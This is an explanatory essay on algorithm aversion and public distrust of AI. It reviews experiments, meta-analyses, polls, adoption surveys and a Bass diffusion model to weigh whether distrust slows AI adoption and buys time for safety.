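# Public distrust of AI judgment as a brake on adoption and a margin of safety

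## Algorithm aversion, distrust and the idea of a brake

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm's, especially where the algorithm is at least as accurate. The idea comes from the psychology of decision-making. The best-known experiments on it predate chatbots, and the "algorithm" in them is usually a statistical formula that forecasts something from a few facts. Public distrust of AI, which pollsters measure, is broader. It covers the quality of AI's judgment, the companies that build AI, and AI's effects on jobs and society.

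Either attitude might slow the spread of AI. Many commentators count that as a loss, since people who turn down a better tool get worse results. Others see a benefit, because slower adoption gives lawmakers, employers and safety researchers more time to prepare. Who is right depends partly on what people are averse to and when, and there is good experimental evidence on that.

### Why two well-known experiments disagree

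Research on algorithm aversion grew out of studies comparing statistical rules with human forecasters. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 such studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the rules did better. A pooled analysis published in 2000 covered 136 studies and put the rules' average advantage at 10%. Experts who heard such results tended not to believe them.

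In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) looked for a cause of people's reluctance to rely on algorithms. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played the role of a university admissions officer. They used the application data of real business students to forecast how well each had gone on to do, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Before making ten paid forecasts, each participant chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The bonus was a dollar for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The researchers varied what participants saw before choosing. Some made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some saw how accurate the model was, some saw both, and a control group saw neither.

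The model outperformed human forecasters in every study. Human forecasts contained 15–29% more error on the student task and 90–97% more on a task that involved ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of results, and 610 of them (83%) saw the model do better, but even this group was among the least likely to choose it. Among those who had seen the model do better, the effect was not statistically significant in the smaller of the two airline studies, but it was in a replication with 1,036 people.

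Participants seem to have learned more from the model's mistakes than from their own. In the admissions study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Confidence in one's own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. In the large airline study, the control group expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and a human to place 17, but the model placed 6 and humans placed 2. Although both fell far short of expectations, on the whole only the model lost people's confidence as a result.

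Four years later Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the reverse. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm and not a person. To measure it they had people make an estimate, receive advice and then revise, and computed

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

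In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, and all received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then moved halfway to the advice, to 153, gave it a weight of 0.5. Those told that an algorithm had produced the advice gave it a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those told that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' guesses. People also gave more weight to advice attributed to an algorithm when they forecast songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers on average expected algorithm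 aversion.

The two papers conflict much less than their titles do. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Neither did Dietvorst's control groups, which, as Logg and colleagues point out, preferred the model or were indifferent. In Dietvorst's studies, the aversion appeared among participants who had seen the model make mistakes.

People's willingness to use a model also depends on whose forecast it is compared with. In most of Dietvorst's studies the alternative was the participant's own forecast, and people think well of their own judgment. When Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without any performance data, 88% of participants chose the model over another participant's forecast, while 66% chose it over their own. So some apparent distrust of machines is a preference for one's own judgment. That can't explain all of it, though, because one of Dietvorst's studies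 compared the model with a different person's forecasts, and watching the model err still put people off.

Later work complicates the picture. A meta-analysis of 163 studies, described in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), found that people prefer AI only where they think it is more capable and the task is impersonal. But if visible errors are a main trigger of aversion, it should restrain AI strongly after a well-publicised failure and weakly where mistakes are hard to see, even if they are common. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to use algorithms much more willingly when the errors, or the algorithm itself, are out of sight, as they often are for a patient in a doctor's office.

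### When aversion is a mistake

Whether people are right to prefer humans or machines depends on how accurate each is. The goal is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system as much as its accuracy on the task warrants.

Logg and colleagues told some of 671 participants that their advice came from one person picked at random out of 314, and others that it came from an algorithm drawing on the estimates of all 314. Statistically, the best policy is to give a single stranger's guess the same weight as one's own (0.5), and to replace one's own estimate entirely with the average of 314 guesses (a weight of 1). Participants gave the stranger's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. They showed algorithm appreciation, but they also under-used the algorithm by a wider margin than the stranger. Professionals can do worse. In another of the experiments, 70 American national security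 specialists discounted nearly all advice, and when an algorithm advised them, they forecast less accurately than members of the public. People can also rely too heavily on algorithms. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes people who defer to an algorithm even though they know something that contradicts it.

Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), both at Harvard Law School, apply the same test to aversion in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, a survey of its motives. If the algorithm does better than people, aversion looks like a mistake. If nobody knows which does better, it may or may not be one. If people do better, they are right to be averse. The test gives different results for different motives in the survey.

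Dietvorst found that people forgive a human's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's. This is an error whenever the algorithm still outperforms the human despite its mistakes. It is also an error to reject an algorithm merely because one cannot see why it works. Sunstein and Gaffe give the example of a program that predicts which jokes a person will find funny better than the person's friends and family can. People distrust it at first, but trust it more once they learn how it draws on the tastes of many others.

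A belief in special human skill is harder to assess. Sunstein and Gaffe cite research on bail decisions, where a judge must predict whether a defendant will flee or offend. In that research, algorithms outperform 90% of judges, and the top 10% of judges outperform the algorithms. A judge who overrules the algorithm might be in that top 10%, but nobody, including the judge, can easily tell at the time.

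People also reject algorithms for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. A retiree may pick his own investments, knowing that a program would earn him more, because he wants to make the choice himself. Many people feel that a human being ought to decide who goes to jail or who receives asylum, whatever the error rates. Calling this a mistake would assume that accuracy is all anyone should want. Still, rejecting a more accurate algorithm means accepting more errors, and the harm may be greatest in grave decisions, where the moral discomfort is strongest and a better forecast would do the most good.

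Apparent aversion may also be a sound judgment about whose interests an algorithm serves. One study found ride-sharing drivers ignoring software that told them where to wait for passengers. The software maximised use of the whole fleet, and Sunstein and Gaffe note that an individual driver might have earned more by ignoring it.

### Four things that go by the name of distrust

In public arguments about AI, people tend to conflate aversion shown in a choice, distrust reported in a poll, refusal to use AI, and political opposition to it. Any of these can occur without the others, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest.

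People show algorithm aversion when they can choose between a human and an algorithm and pick the human. A poll answer, by contrast, has no consequences for the respondent. Sunstein and Gaffe report emerging evidence that people follow algorithmic advice more consistently when they make actual judgments than when they answer hypothetical questions, so polls may overstate how much people will avoid algorithms.

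People and organizations can decline to use an algorithm without distrusting it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, which found that many did not forecast with algorithms and that those that did made fewer errors. Some of the firms that did not use algorithms may have distrusted them, while others may have lacked the data, the staff or the inclination to change a routine.

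Political opposition works through law and protest, and it binds people who have no objection themselves. In July 2019 Oakland, California, became the third American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. Toyama (2019), in *Bring on the Technology Bans*, took the ban as a sign of how the public might respond to AI. More accurate facial recognition would not reassure an opponent who fears surveillance, and might make the fear worse. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* similarly argues that the original Luddites, the English craftsmen whose name became a word for technophobia, objected to the machines' effects on people and to who controlled the terms of change.

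### Brakes and safety margins

Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption spreads, including the accompanying changes to organisations, norms and laws. A hospital adopts a diagnostic program when it decides to use it. Diffusion includes the retraining of the hospital's doctors, insurers' rules on who pays for an error, and patients' gradual acceptance that software reads their scans.

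A brake is anything that slows adoption or diffusion, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A safety margin is slack that lowers the chance or severity of serious harm, and only some brakes provide one.

Suppose a court declines for ten years to use a bail algorithm that forecasts better than nearly all its judges. If the algorithm has no hidden defect, the delay adds no margin of safety and leaves the court with ten years of worse forecasts, which according to Sunstein and Gaffe can mean more crime, more imprisonment or both.

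Suppose a tax agency wants software to choose whom to audit, and its staff refuse to switch it on until somebody has checked whom it picks. They have reason to worry, since Sunstein and Gaffe cite a 2023 study of American tax audits as showing that an algorithm discriminated by race. If the check finds such a bias and the agency corrects it, the delay has prevented harm. If the staff had instead stalled for a year and then switched on the same program, the delay would only have postponed the same audits of the same people.

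Casey and Nzau took the hopeful view of slow adoption early, in *Putting on the brakes*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank (May 2019, according to Casey's publication list, *Policy and Other Writing*). Some forecasts then held that automation might eliminate over 40% of jobs within a decade or two. Casey and Nzau objected that the most alarming forecasts assumed firms would adopt the technology almost at once. Firms have to bear the cost of reorganising and deal with public resistance. In a survey by the American Automobile Association, more than 70% of drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in an autonomous vehicle, up from about 60% in 2017, and people in Phoenix had attacked and vandalised the self-driving cars of Waymo, Google's former vehicle project. *Putting on the brakes* concluded that change would come more slowly than expected, giving "an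 opportunity to prepare better" through education, retraining and a stronger safety net.

Casey and Nzau's argument is modest. The harm they considered was unemployment, and they did not try to measure how much of the slowness came from public attitudes rather than ordinary business costs, or show that anyone would take the opportunity. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, saw mostly harm in such caution. Its *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argued that policies based on speculative fears would limit AI's development and discourage its adoption, at the expense of growth and social progress, and that governments should fix specific problems if they occurred.

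Waiting for problems to occur runs into the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they see the effects, the technology is established and hard to change. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) compares the later stage to putting genies back in their bottles. A brake on adoption could prolong the stage at which change is easy, but it could also delay the discovery of problems, since people find many of them only through use.

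Distrust might do some good without delaying anything, if sceptical users catch errors that trusting ones miss. Reluctance to replace people might also slow gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI takes over human roles. The larger claim is that distrust buys time against catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. For that claim to hold, four things must be true:

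1. Distrust slows adoption. People who tell pollsters that AI worries them must also decline to use it, or stop others from using it.
2. The delay reaches the dangerous uses. Patients who insist on a human doctor do not thereby slow the work inside an AI company's laboratory.
3. Somebody uses the time, to make systems safer or to build institutions that can control them.
4. The gain in safety exceeds the cost, which includes every worse diagnosis and worse forecast that people accept in the meantime.

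## How much people distrust AI, and which way the trend runs

Experiments and polls seem to show opposite trends in how people view AI. Across hundreds of experiments, people's preference for human judgment is small on average and has been shrinking. Pollsters, who have asked about AI for years, find that most Americans say it is developing too fast and that on several measures their opinion of it has worsened.

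### How large the aversion is

Experiments on aversion use different tasks and different scales. To combine them, researchers convert each result into a common unit called an effect size. The usual one is Cohen's d, which in this field is

d = (average response to AI − average response to a human) ÷ standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely individual responses spread around the average. A negative d means that people respond less favourably to AI. Suppose people rate a piece of financial advice 5 out of 7 when they think a person wrote it and 4.7 when they think an AI did, and the standard deviation is 1.5 points. Then d is −0.2, which is small. A randomly chosen rating from those who think a person wrote the advice will be higher than one from those who think an AI did about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. At a d of −0.5, the figure is about 64%.

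The meta-analysis mentioned earlier, *AI aversion or appreciation* (Qin and colleagues, 2025), pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It found that people prefer AI only where they think it more capable than humans and the task is impersonal. The effect size (d) was 0.27 in AI's favour where both conditions held and −0.50 otherwise. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example that people readily turn to AI for forecasting stock trends but often don't for diagnosing skin cancer, even if AI is more accurate. Patients feel that a doctor has to understand their particular circumstances.

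People are about as averse to AI when one condition is missing as when both are. With eight outliers removed, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* reports an effect size (d) of −0.43 where people thought AI was more capable but the task was personal, −0.47 where the task was impersonal but people didn't think AI was more capable, and −0.36 where neither condition held. So better AI should reduce aversion in impersonal work once people notice the improvement, but much of the aversion in medicine may remain.

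These averages combine very uneven results. Even for capable AI on impersonal tasks, four out of five new studies should fall between −0.14 and 0.67, according to the supplement, so a new study could easily find mild aversion where the theory predicts appreciation. The studies are also old. All those listed in the supplement date from 2000 to 2022, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Most participants were judging algorithms and robots that few of them had ever used.

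### Signs that it is shrinking

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, studied consumers' responses to AI and how they changed over time. Across 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants, the average d was −0.21. Responses became less negative over that period, and aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. The change was clearest in people's views of AI's competence and performance.

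They also argue that resistance to AI is often an artifact of how researchers study it. Resistance was weaker in studies that more closely resembled real life. A participant who reads a paragraph about an imaginary robot surgeon has little to judge by except the word "robot", whereas a customer using a real product can see whether it works.

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) reached a similar average by a different method. Across 287 effect sizes from 61 publications, covering 119,358 people, it found a d of −0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to −0.08. Individual effects ranged from −2.04 to 1.53, and at least a quarter of them favoured AI by 0.26 or more. Acceptance rose by 0.02 a year, other things equal. At that rate an average gap of 0.15 would close in seven or eight years, though the trend may not be linear.

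Li and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that aversion will fade on its own. Acceptance was 0.335 lower when the AI carried out a decision with little or no human intervention than when it only gave advice, a gap equal to about seventeen years of the upward trend. As companies move from chatbots that advise to agents that act, people could be asked to accept more autonomy faster than they grow comfortable with it. Acceptance was also lower in tasks that involved moral judgment (by 0.204) or sensitive personal data (by 0.228).

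The three meta-analyses disagree on some points that matter for the trend. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a body, such as robots, while Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for intangible algorithms. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026) agree with Zehnle and colleagues in a newer meta-analysis of travellers, *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*. They also found that aversion weakened or even reversed in highly embarrassing situations, where a traveller may be glad that nobody is judging.

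The disagreement over behaviour is more serious. If realistic studies show less aversion, people should accept AI more readily in practice than in theory, and emerging evidence reported by Sunstein and Gaffe suggests that they do. Yet Li and colleagues found that, with other factors held constant, acceptance was 0.266 lower when researchers measured what people did or intended to do than when they measured attitudes. Qin and colleagues also found weaker appreciation for behaviour. Acceptance was 0.36 higher, though, in studies that paid participants extra, for instance for accuracy. In real life people act with something at stake, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger. Only 7 of the 287 effect sizes in Li's data came from real-world settings, which is too few to settle the question.

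### Opinion after ChatGPT

Most of this experimental work can't show how attitudes changed once ordinary people had generative AI on their phones. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares survey answers from 1,514 Swiss residents in early 2022 with answers to the same questions from a new sample of 1,488 in the summer of 2023. Respondents considered seven decisions, including setting an insurance premium, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job and releasing a prisoner. For each, they said how acceptable it would be for an AI system to decide, and how much control a human should have.

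Acceptance fell significantly in at least four of the seven cases. Averaged across all seven, the share of answers calling an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share saying a human should decide without any AI involvement rose from 18% to 26%. Most people still wanted some combination of human and AI, but their share fell from 72% to 67%. By the second wave, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT, so many had some experience with the technology.

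Baumann and colleagues can't show what caused the drop, but they suspect that news coverage contributed. Swiss coverage of AI tripled over the period, and much of it was about failures. The choice of decisions also matters, because several of the seven are morally loaded and the acceptance question was about AI making the decision itself. Li and colleagues found acceptance lowest under those conditions, so people could have grown more comfortable with AI for everyday tasks over the same months. But the view that "only a human should decide" is close to plain aversion, and it became more common, although the meta-analyses would lead one to expect the opposite.

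American pollsters have followed opinion for longer. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington, has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives Pew's latest results, from June 2026. Gallup (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026) and Quinnipiac University (2026) ask instead about the harm and good AI does.

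| Share of American adults who say | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 50% (June 2025) | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% |
| AI will lead to fewer American jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 64% (August 2024) | 71% |

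Whether distrust is growing depends on the starting date. In Pew's series, nearly all of the increase came in the eight months after ChatGPT's launch, and the total has barely changed since. Gallup's figures fell, then returned to their 2023 level. Only Quinnipiac, whose series on this question began in 2025, shows a steep rise throughout. Fear for jobs has risen in all three organisations' polls.

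Pew's total has stayed flat, but concern has shifted toward younger adults. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Gallup finds that 47% of adults under 30 now say AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Young adults are among the heaviest users of chatbots, so unfamiliarity can't explain their growing concern.

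People object to the pace of AI as well as its effects. In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% called AI's development too fast and 8% too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) called it too fast. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect the country's workers. Only about half gave promoting innovation the same importance, so respondents were not just endorsing every goal on the list.

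Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%.

### Other countries

Distrust of AI varies widely between countries. In a five-country online poll of 5,000 people, the public relations firm Edelman (2025) found that 49% of Americans reject the growing use of AI and 17% embrace it, while in China 10% reject it and 54% embrace it. The share rejecting it was 46% in the United Kingdom, 42% in Germany and 24% in Brazil. "Reject" is Edelman's label for the bottom two points of a five-point scale of feelings, so the result doesn't mean that half of Americans refuse to use AI. Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to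 criticise a technology that their government promotes.

Other polls show a similar but less extreme pattern. The Economics Observatory, a British research-communication project, notes that in a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, concern about AI outweighed excitement everywhere except Israel and South Korea. It also cites Ipsos polling in which people in every country with an income per head below about $36,000 expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI, while people in rich countries, except Singapore, were the most cautious. One explanation is that people in poorer countries see AI as a way to make up for missing skills, while people in richer ones see it as a rival for their office jobs.

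The experiments only partly match this pattern. Qin and colleagues found stronger aversion in countries with more education and internet use, which tend to be richer. But Li and colleagues found somewhat higher acceptance of AI in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom than elsewhere, although English-speaking countries are among the most worried in Pew's survey. People in one country can evidently be more willing than others to accept an AI's help with a task even if they are more worried about AI's place in society.

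### What polls cannot show

Poll results depend on which answers people are offered. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% choose that answer, while 39% say it does more harm and 9% say more good. Quinnipiac offers no middle answer, and 55% say more harm and 34% more good. Pessimists therefore outnumber optimists by about four to one in Gallup's poll but by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac also asks about respondents' own day-to-day lives, but much of the gap must come from the lack of a middle answer.

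Trends are just as unreliable if the question changes between surveys. In 2021 Pew described AI to respondents as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, but it dropped that description from the next round on (Pew Research Center, 2026). The widely quoted rise from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026 therefore compares answers to two different questions. The change had little effect on the trend here, because the new wording produced almost the same figure (38%) in December 2022, before the jump. Some findings also hold under different wordings. When Pew asked about AI's pace and offered "not sure" as an answer, 16% chose it, but 63% still chose "too quickly", within a point of AP-NORC's result.

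These polls also don't measure salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with others. AP-NORC asked respondents to rate goals for AI policy, but not to weigh AI against the cost of living or health care, or to say how much they would give up to slow it down. A person can sincerely think AI is moving too fast without letting that affect how they vote or what they buy. A 64% majority with mild views may have less political influence than a small minority with strong ones.

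Some apparent distrust of AI is distrust of whoever holds office. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Much of this shift would presumably reverse if the presidency changed parties again, regardless of developments in AI.

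Many people who distrust AI have used it. In an Economist/YouGov poll (2026), 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI, and 63% had used it.

### How aversion can fall while distrust grows

Aversion to AI concerns whether a person or an AI would do a single task better, while distrust also covers worries about jobs and the conduct of AI companies. The same person can therefore expect AI to do a task well and still distrust it.

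Improvements in AI can make people doubt its abilities less but worry about it more. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI performs worse than people fell between 2023 and 2026, by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Over the same years, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 75% to 79%. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune's report, said his main worry about AI was job losses, including his own. He imagines self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock, a prospect that would worry him less if he thought they couldn't drive.

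Part of this split could be due to timing, however. The meta-analyses rest largely on studies from before ChatGPT and the polls mostly on interviews after it, so aversion could have fallen until 2022 and then risen again. The Swiss survey would fit that pattern. Gallup's survey is a better test because it covers both ability and harm over the same three years, and it supports only a weaker version of the split. Americans came to think somewhat better of AI's abilities, though most still rate it below people at most tasks, but they did not come to see it more favourably overall (40% saw more harm than good in 2023, 39% in 2026). Trust in AI's answers has hardly changed either. Quinnipiac found that 22% of Americans trusted the information AI generates most or almost all of the time in 2025, and 21% in 2026, while the share using AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51%.

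Which attitude matters depends on how distrust is supposed to make people safer. If sceptical users are supposed to catch an AI's errors, then aversion matters most, because people who take its answers on trust will catch few of them, whatever they tell a pollster about AI and society. How much people lose by refusing better machine judgment also depends on aversion. For example, a patient who wants AI regulated but follows an accurate AI diagnosis has lost nothing medically.

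Political distrust matters when laws, protests or planning disputes slow a technology, as with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Of the two kinds of distrust, it is also the only one with much chance of slowing work inside an AI company's own laboratory, where the company doesn't have to win over wary customers. Both kinds contribute to the reluctance to replace judges, teachers or carers, since people may doubt that a machine can do the job well or think that a person should do it regardless. If only the doubt is fading, as the experiments suggest, that reluctance will increasingly rest on the belief that some roles belong to people.

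## Whether distrust slows adoption

Distrust can slow the adoption of AI only if people act on it, and polls give little sign that most people do. More Americans used AI for research in 2026 than in 2025, though no more of them trusted its answers. Studies of actual choices find that distrust does slow adoption, but unevenly. The effect is strongest where customers know they are dealing with a machine and can easily get a person instead. It is much weaker where an employer or software company chooses for them, or where AI is the default.

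### What else slows AI down

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes one of the best-known arguments that AI will spread slowly. They divide a technology's progress into four stages: invention, which produces new methods such as large language models; innovation, which turns those methods into products; adoption; and diffusion. They expect AI's full effects to take decades because every stage has limits on its speed.

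For products, the main limit is reliability. The American company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed. Adoption takes time because people have to learn new habits. Diffusion through the economy can take longer still, because organisations often have to restructure. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, and factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Legal requirements, such as approval for medical devices, add further delay. So does liability, since a doctor who relies on a bad recommendation risks a malpractice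 suit. Cost matters less than it did for computers, at least to individuals, who can try a chatbot without buying an expensive machine.

Distrust is hard to separate from these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor mention one form of it, the reluctance of people and organisations to share sensitive data with AI companies. But distrust can also contribute to the other limits. Worried voters may push lawmakers to regulate, and wary doctors may make a hospital test a tool for longer. An analyst would probably attribute the first delay to law and the second to reliability. Analysts can just as easily mistake good judgment for distrust when someone avoids a bad product. To isolate distrust, researchers have to offer people a choice between a human and a machine that perform equally well at the same cost, and see whether the label alone changes what they choose.

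People also disagree about whether AI is spreading slowly. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that AI has spread faster than most technologies in history. By August 2024, under two years after ChatGPT's launch, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this use filled only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but the figure included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

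Critics answer that surveys of individuals miss the AI that businesses run inside their own systems, and that slow adoption by institutions is weak evidence of how much AI will eventually change. The figures are also old by the standards of the field. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, that wouldn't show that distrust is the cause. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) relays a similar argument from the financial firm Citadel Securities, which attributes slow adoption to bottlenecks within institutions. Fast adoption wouldn't show that distrust has no effect, since adoption might have been faster without it.

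### Late adopters and permanent refusers

Distrust could make people adopt AI later, or it could make some of them never adopt it. The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 to describe how new products spread, helps to show the difference. If F is the share of the population that has adopted, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The last factor, 1 − F, is the share that hasn't adopted yet. These people adopt at a rate p on their own initiative, and at a further rate qF because others have done so. The second rate rises as the product spreads, so adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as the product runs out of new customers. If nobody has adopted at the start, half the population has done so after

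ln(2 + q/p) ÷ (p + q) years.

Suppose p is 0.02 a year and q is 0.4, which are illustrative values and not estimates for AI. Half the population then adopts within about 7.4 years. If distrust makes people less inclined to copy their neighbours, so that q is only 0.3, it takes about 8.9 years, a year and a half longer, though everyone still adopts eventually.

Suppose instead that one person in five permanently refuses to adopt, while q stays at 0.4 among the rest. Half the population then adopts within about 8.5 years, and the total never exceeds 80%.

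| Share that has adopted | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distrust (q = 0.4) | 25% | 76% | over 99% |
| Distrust weakens imitation (q = 0.3) | 20% | 60% | 97% |
| One in five never adopts (q = 0.4 among the rest) | 20% | 61% | 80% |

For the first ten years, the two kinds of distrust have almost the same effect on total adoption. ChatGPT is only four years old, so if AI spreads at anything like this pace, researchers can't yet tell from the total whether distrust is postponing use or ruling it out for some people. Nor can they tell whether distrust is causing a delay, because a high price or a poor product could also lower q. To learn more, they have to ask people why they don't use AI, or observe the choices people make.

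### What non-users and their countries reveal

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, first asked about generative AI in 2025. Its survey covered around 330,000 people, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools*. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months. Among those who hadn't, 64% said the main reason was that they didn't need it. Another 14% weren't sure how to use it, 9% didn't know about it, and only 7% named privacy and security. Even if everyone who named privacy and security had used it, the share of users would have risen by less than five percentage points.

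Distrust looks more important when people can give several reasons for not using AI. In a survey by Spain's statistics office, INE, 67.1% of non-users said they didn't need generative AI, but 43.8% mentioned concern about privacy, security or protection. So worry seems common among non-users but rarely the deciding factor. Both surveys may miss some distrust of AI's judgment, though, since people who expect poor answers may well say they don't need them.

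Differences between countries don't suggest that distrust slows adoption much either. Eurostat found the highest use in Norway (56%), Denmark (48%), and Switzerland, Estonia and Malta (47% each), and the lowest in Romania (18%), Italy (20%) and Bulgaria (23%). In global polls, people in rich countries tend to be the most cautious about AI, but in Europe several of the richest countries use it most. The Swiss became noticeably less willing to let AI make important decisions between 2022 and 2023, yet by 2025 nearly half of them were using generative AI.

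These comparisons are crude, because countries differ in many ways besides trust. Within the EU, 64% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74. The share was 49% among people with a high level of education and 22% among those with little or none. A better test would compare people of similar age, education and income who differ in how much they trust AI. Eurostat's published figures can't be used for this because they don't include trust.

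Some people may also use AI without admitting it. Euronews' *Who uses AI in Europe and where it's still taboo* (2026) suggests this may be happening in countries with very low reported use. This is a guess, and the reported EU total leaves little room for widespread concealment, since OpenAI's own count of active users came to about 26% of the EU's population. But where a taboo does lead people to hide their use, distrust appears to slow adoption more than it actually does.

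Companies give mostly practical reasons for not using AI. European businesses most often cite a lack of technical expertise, Euronews (2026) reports. About 8% cite privacy and data protection, 7.5% unclear legal consequences and 3.5% ethical considerations. Only 2% say AI wouldn't be useful to them.

### Customers who avoid chatbots

Customer service provides more direct evidence, because customers can often choose between a machine and a person. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that 49% would have been willing to use a company's chatbot if it had provided one, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant the last time they needed help. Part of that gap must come from companies that offered no chatbot. But only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, much as participants in Dietvorst's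 experiments lost faith in a model after seeing it make mistakes.

The same customers were about three times as likely to have used another company's generative AI tool as the chatbot of the company they were dealing with. This suggests that many of them avoided company chatbots because they expected them to waste their time, rather than because they distrusted AI in general.

Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, studied what puts people off chatbots. They first surveyed 400 people about recent dealings with customer service. Nearly four in five chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with at most a third of those who dealt with a person. But chatbots had solved the problem only 34–42% of the time, while human agents had done so 79–87% of the time. A customer who tries the chatbot therefore often ends up waiting for a person anyway.

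Trying a customer-service chatbot before waiting for a person can save time, even if the chatbot often fails. If the wait for a person is ten minutes, and a chatbot answers at once, takes one minute and fails half the time, customers who start with the chatbot spend six minutes on average (1 + 0.5 × 10) instead of ten. Kagan and colleagues gave participants a series of choices like this one, which affected how long they actually had to wait. Participants chose the chatbot less often than they would have if they had only wanted to save time.

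Most of this reluctance had nothing to do with AI, since it also appeared when Kagan and colleagues removed all mention of humans and bots and offered two unlabelled queues. People disliked not knowing how long they would wait and having to start again with somebody else. In preliminary tests close to the ideal comparison, where the two options worked identically and only the labels and visual cues differed, the researchers found no algorithm aversion.

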